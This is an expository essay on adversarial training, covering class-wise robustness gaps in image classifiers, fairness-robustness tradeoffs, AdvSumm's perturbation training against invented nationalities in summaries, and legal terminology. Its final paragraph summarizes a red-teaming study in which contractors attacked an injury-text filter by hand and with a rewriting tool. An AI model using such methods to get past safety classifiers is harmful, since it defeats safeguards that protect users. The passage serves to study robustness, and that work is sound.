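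Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Adversarial Robustness on Accuracy Disparity*, object that the earlier proofs depend on specially chosen numbers. They analyse two classes with the same spread whose sizes may differ. If the sizes are equal, robustness lowers clean accuracy by the same amount for both. If one class is larger, robustness also shifts errors from the larger class to the smaller. In one of their examples, the larger class is about 7.4 times as common, and the best ordinary classifier misclassifies fewer than 0.1% of either class. The best robust classifier still does that well on the larger class but misclassifies half of the smaller one.

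This adds a second cause without refuting the first. Unequal class sizes cannot explain the gap on CIFAR-10, where the classes are the same size. Hu and colleagues study only clean accuracy, and they find that the effect of class size changes when the data contain many extreme values.

### Attempts to close the gap

Xu and colleagues tried to even out error across classes by giving more weight to any class whose error exceeded the average by more than a set margin. This helped with unaltered images but did little for images so close to the decision boundary that a small change can push them across. When they gave more weight to these boundary errors for deer, the model made more mistakes on unaltered deer. They then also gave weak classes a larger perturbation budget, up to 16/255.

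With both measures, the error of the worst class under attack fell from 82.7% to 69.5%. The average error under attack fell from 56.4% to 52.7%, but the average error on clean images rose from 15.5% to 17.0%. PGD was the only attack used, so a stronger one might cause more errors.

Later methods mostly vary the same two settings. *DAFA* (2024) reports that earlier methods usually raised the worst class's accuracy but lowered the average, or the reverse. Its method changes the weights and budgets for each class. On CIFAR-10, it raised the worst class's accuracy under attack by over 9 points and kept the average close to the original.

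Zhi, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Fair Class-wise Robustness*, still found a gap of 50.7 points after standard adversarial training, with 71.9% accuracy under attack for ships and 21.2% for cats. They let a second adversary choose the class weights:

$$\min_{\theta}\ \max_{w}\ \sum_k w_k R_k(\theta)$$

Here R_k is the average loss on attacked images of class k, and the weights w_k add up to one. With no other limit, the adversary would put all the weight on the worst class. Zhi and colleagues restrict how far the weights can move from a reference distribution. If the reference gives every class equal weight and the limit is tight, the maximum under their measure of distance equals the mean loss plus a multiple of its standard deviation across classes. Training then penalizes differences in loss between classes as well as errors.

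*FERD* (2025) states that improving overall robustness "inevitably" creates large differences between classes. That is too strong, since Xu and colleagues improved both average and worst-class robustness. Still, the differences are common enough that an average alone is a poor summary. *GF-Score* (2026) proposes a way to measure these differences for any trained model without running attacks.

### Fairness between groups of people

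The "unfairness" in these experiments is between image classes, such as cats and cars, or different digits on house numbers. Xu and colleagues warn that a face-recognition system might protect some ethnic groups less than others, but they did not test such a system.

*On the Effects of Fairness to Adversarial Vulnerability* (2024) blurs this distinction. It correctly describes the finding of Xu and colleagues as a difference between classes in one passage, but elsewhere cites them, together with a second study, for the claim that adversarial training can disproportionately harm "certain protected groups". Of these cases, this is the clearest sign that a shared term led to a result being overstated, though the term is "fairness" rather than "adversarial training". The paper's own findings do not depend on that claim.

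Those findings concern the opposite effect, that of fairness on robustness. The paper shows that requiring equal error rates can make a classifier easier to attack, as the last row of the table of boundaries illustrates. Equalizing the errors moves the boundary away from class B and into the denser class A, so a small change can push more examples across it. The average error under attack rises from 15.1% to 17.1%. The paper reports the same conflict in larger networks, including ones trained on photographs of faces.

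A classifier can also be fair on ordinary inputs and unfair on altered ones. In *To be Robust and to be Fair*, Chai and Wang (2023) attacked a classifier of celebrity photographs and compared its true positive rate, the share of real positives it identifies, for younger and older people. The attack widened the gap between the groups from 0.03 to 0.86. A gap of 0.86 means the classifier identified at least 86% of the positives in one group and at most 14% in the other.

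The adversary uses PGD but maximizes the difference between the groups' average predictions. This raises everyone's score in the group that already does better and lowers everyone's score in the other. In a loan example, the attack would push qualified applicants from the disadvantaged group towards rejection, just as an attack on accuracy would. But it would push qualified applicants from the advantaged group further towards approval, which would cause no errors among them.

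The jump to 0.86 may have little to do with fairness specifically. Attackers can make a network without robust training give almost any answer, so they can raise one group's rate and lower the other's. The attack also used an ε of 0.1, which is more than three times the usual value for CIFAR-10 if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

Chai, Jang and colleagues (2025) argue in the later conference paper, *On the Alignment between Fairness and Accuracy*, that robustness to either kind of attack improves robustness to the other. Their method trains on ordinary adversarial examples and adds a fairness constraint. The proofs in the earlier version bound one kind of robustness by the other plus a term that grows with the size of the input and the distance between examples, so the guarantee may be loose for images.

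Chai and Wang explicitly distinguish their subject from the use of an adversary to remove sensitive attributes, so they did not confuse the two methods that share the name. Developers risk overclaiming when they measure fairness only on unaltered data and then describe the model as fair in general.

### Perturbation training against biased summaries

*AdvSumm* (Gupta, Varimalla and colleagues, 2025) uses perturbations to reduce bias directly. Its models summarize news articles and sometimes invent a person's nationality based on their name. One model called a footballer Indian when the article named him Ram Gupta and Vietnamese when it named him Minh Nguyen.

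The models have an encoder, which turns the article into vectors, and a decoder, which writes the summary. During training, the adversary computes one gradient and shifts every value in the encoder's output by 0.01 in the direction that makes the correct summary less likely. The model then learns to write the correct summary from the shifted values. The procedure doesn't specify which names or nationalities matter, so it can address several kinds of bias.

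The test used biographical articles in which the researchers had swapped the names. ROUGE-1 measures how many words a summary shares with a reference summary.

| Model | Invented nationalities, all regions | Invented nationalities, Asian | ROUGE-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART, ordinary training | 5.61% | 13.41% | 43.5 |
| BART, extra paraphrased articles | 3.96% | 8.69% | 41.9 |
| BART, AdvSumm | 1.76% | 4.42% | 40.0 |
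| Flan-T5, ordinary training | 0.76% | 2.39% | 40.0 |
| Flan-T5, AdvSumm | 0.72% | 2.33% | 37.9 |

BART improved substantially. Flan-T5 had little bias of this kind to begin with, and its bias hardly changed, but its summaries got worse by about as many points as those of BART trained on paraphrases. According to the paper's abstract, the method works "without compromising summarization quality", but the discussion later describes the loss as an expected tradeoff.

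Their test of political slant is also weak because it adds up scores for emotionally charged words, so a summary can score well just because it has less content. Raising the budget from 0.01 to 0.1 cut Flan-T5's slant score from 0.84 to 0.45, but it also cut ROUGE-1 from 41.1 to 14.5, so the summaries rated least biased were also badly degraded.

Gupta and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with paraphrased data. Neither comparison shows whether the search for harmful perturbations matters, because random noise of the same size might also have reduced the bias.

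In work on fairness, "adversarial training" can refer to two mechanisms. In debiasing, the adversary is trained to predict a protected attribute, whereas AdvSumm's adversary does not predict nationality. A low error rate on one set of names therefore doesn't show that the encoder has discarded information about nationality, and a small classifier trained on the encoder's output might still recover it. Gupta and colleagues say that they borrowed their method from robustness research, so any confusion would be among readers who know only the term.

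### The words in standards and law

The 2025 NIST taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues uses "adversarial training" in the sense of Mądry and colleagues when it discusses attacks on classifiers. It lists the method with randomized smoothing and formal verification as a defence against altered inputs. A company that uses a second network to remove a protected attribute would not be doing adversarial training in that sense, even if it used the same name.

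The EU's AI Act of 2024 refers to "adversarial testing" rather than adversarial training. Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to conduct and document this testing to find and reduce those risks. The Act's annex on technical documentation gives red teaming as an example. For high-risk systems, Article 15 calls for measures, where appropriate, against inputs designed to cause a mistake, but it does not prescribe adversarial training.

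Testing can reveal a model's failures without correcting them. Fine-tuning on red-team attacks changes the model, so the result still has to be tested. The same tool can serve both purposes, as GPT-Red does at OpenAI, so providers should state in compliance reports whether the attacks used for testing also influenced the training. Neither document provides evidence that anyone has confused testing with training.

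### Three published claims, reworded

Xu and colleagues open their abstract by saying that adversarial training has been "proved to be reliable" for making models more robust. Their own measurements support a narrower statement about image classifiers:

> We trained a CIFAR-10 classifier against a PGD adversary that could change each colour value by up to 8/255. A PGD attack with the same limit then caused errors on 56% of test images, ranging from 34% of cars to 83% of cats. We do not know how the classifier responds to larger changes, other kinds of change or a stronger attack within the same limit.

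For fairness, the claim in *AdvSumm* that the method reduces bias without compromising quality could become:

During fine-tuning, a one-step adversary shifted each value in the encoder's output by 0.01 to make the summary worse. BART then invented a nationality in 1.8% of summaries instead of 5.6% on a fixed set of articles with swapped names, but its ROUGE-1 score fell by 3.4 points. Flan-T5 showed almost no reduction in invented nationalities. Names outside this set may cause more errors, and the encoder may still carry information about nationality.

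Ziegler and colleagues list among their contributions that strict thresholds gave "a high degree of worst-case reliability" on their task. Random stories measure average reliability, so the worst case has to come from the attacks:

"Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability" describes a classifier trained to filter out text in which someone is injured. Contractors attacked it by hand and with a rewriting tool, with no limit on what they could write, and GPT-3 paraphrased some of their attacks. With a strict threshold, the filter missed 2 of 2,447 injuries in random snippets both before and after adversarial training. Contractors with the tool needed an average of 26 minutes to find a failure after training, up from 13. A person who looks for a failure will probably find one, and it may be as blatant as a description of a violent death.
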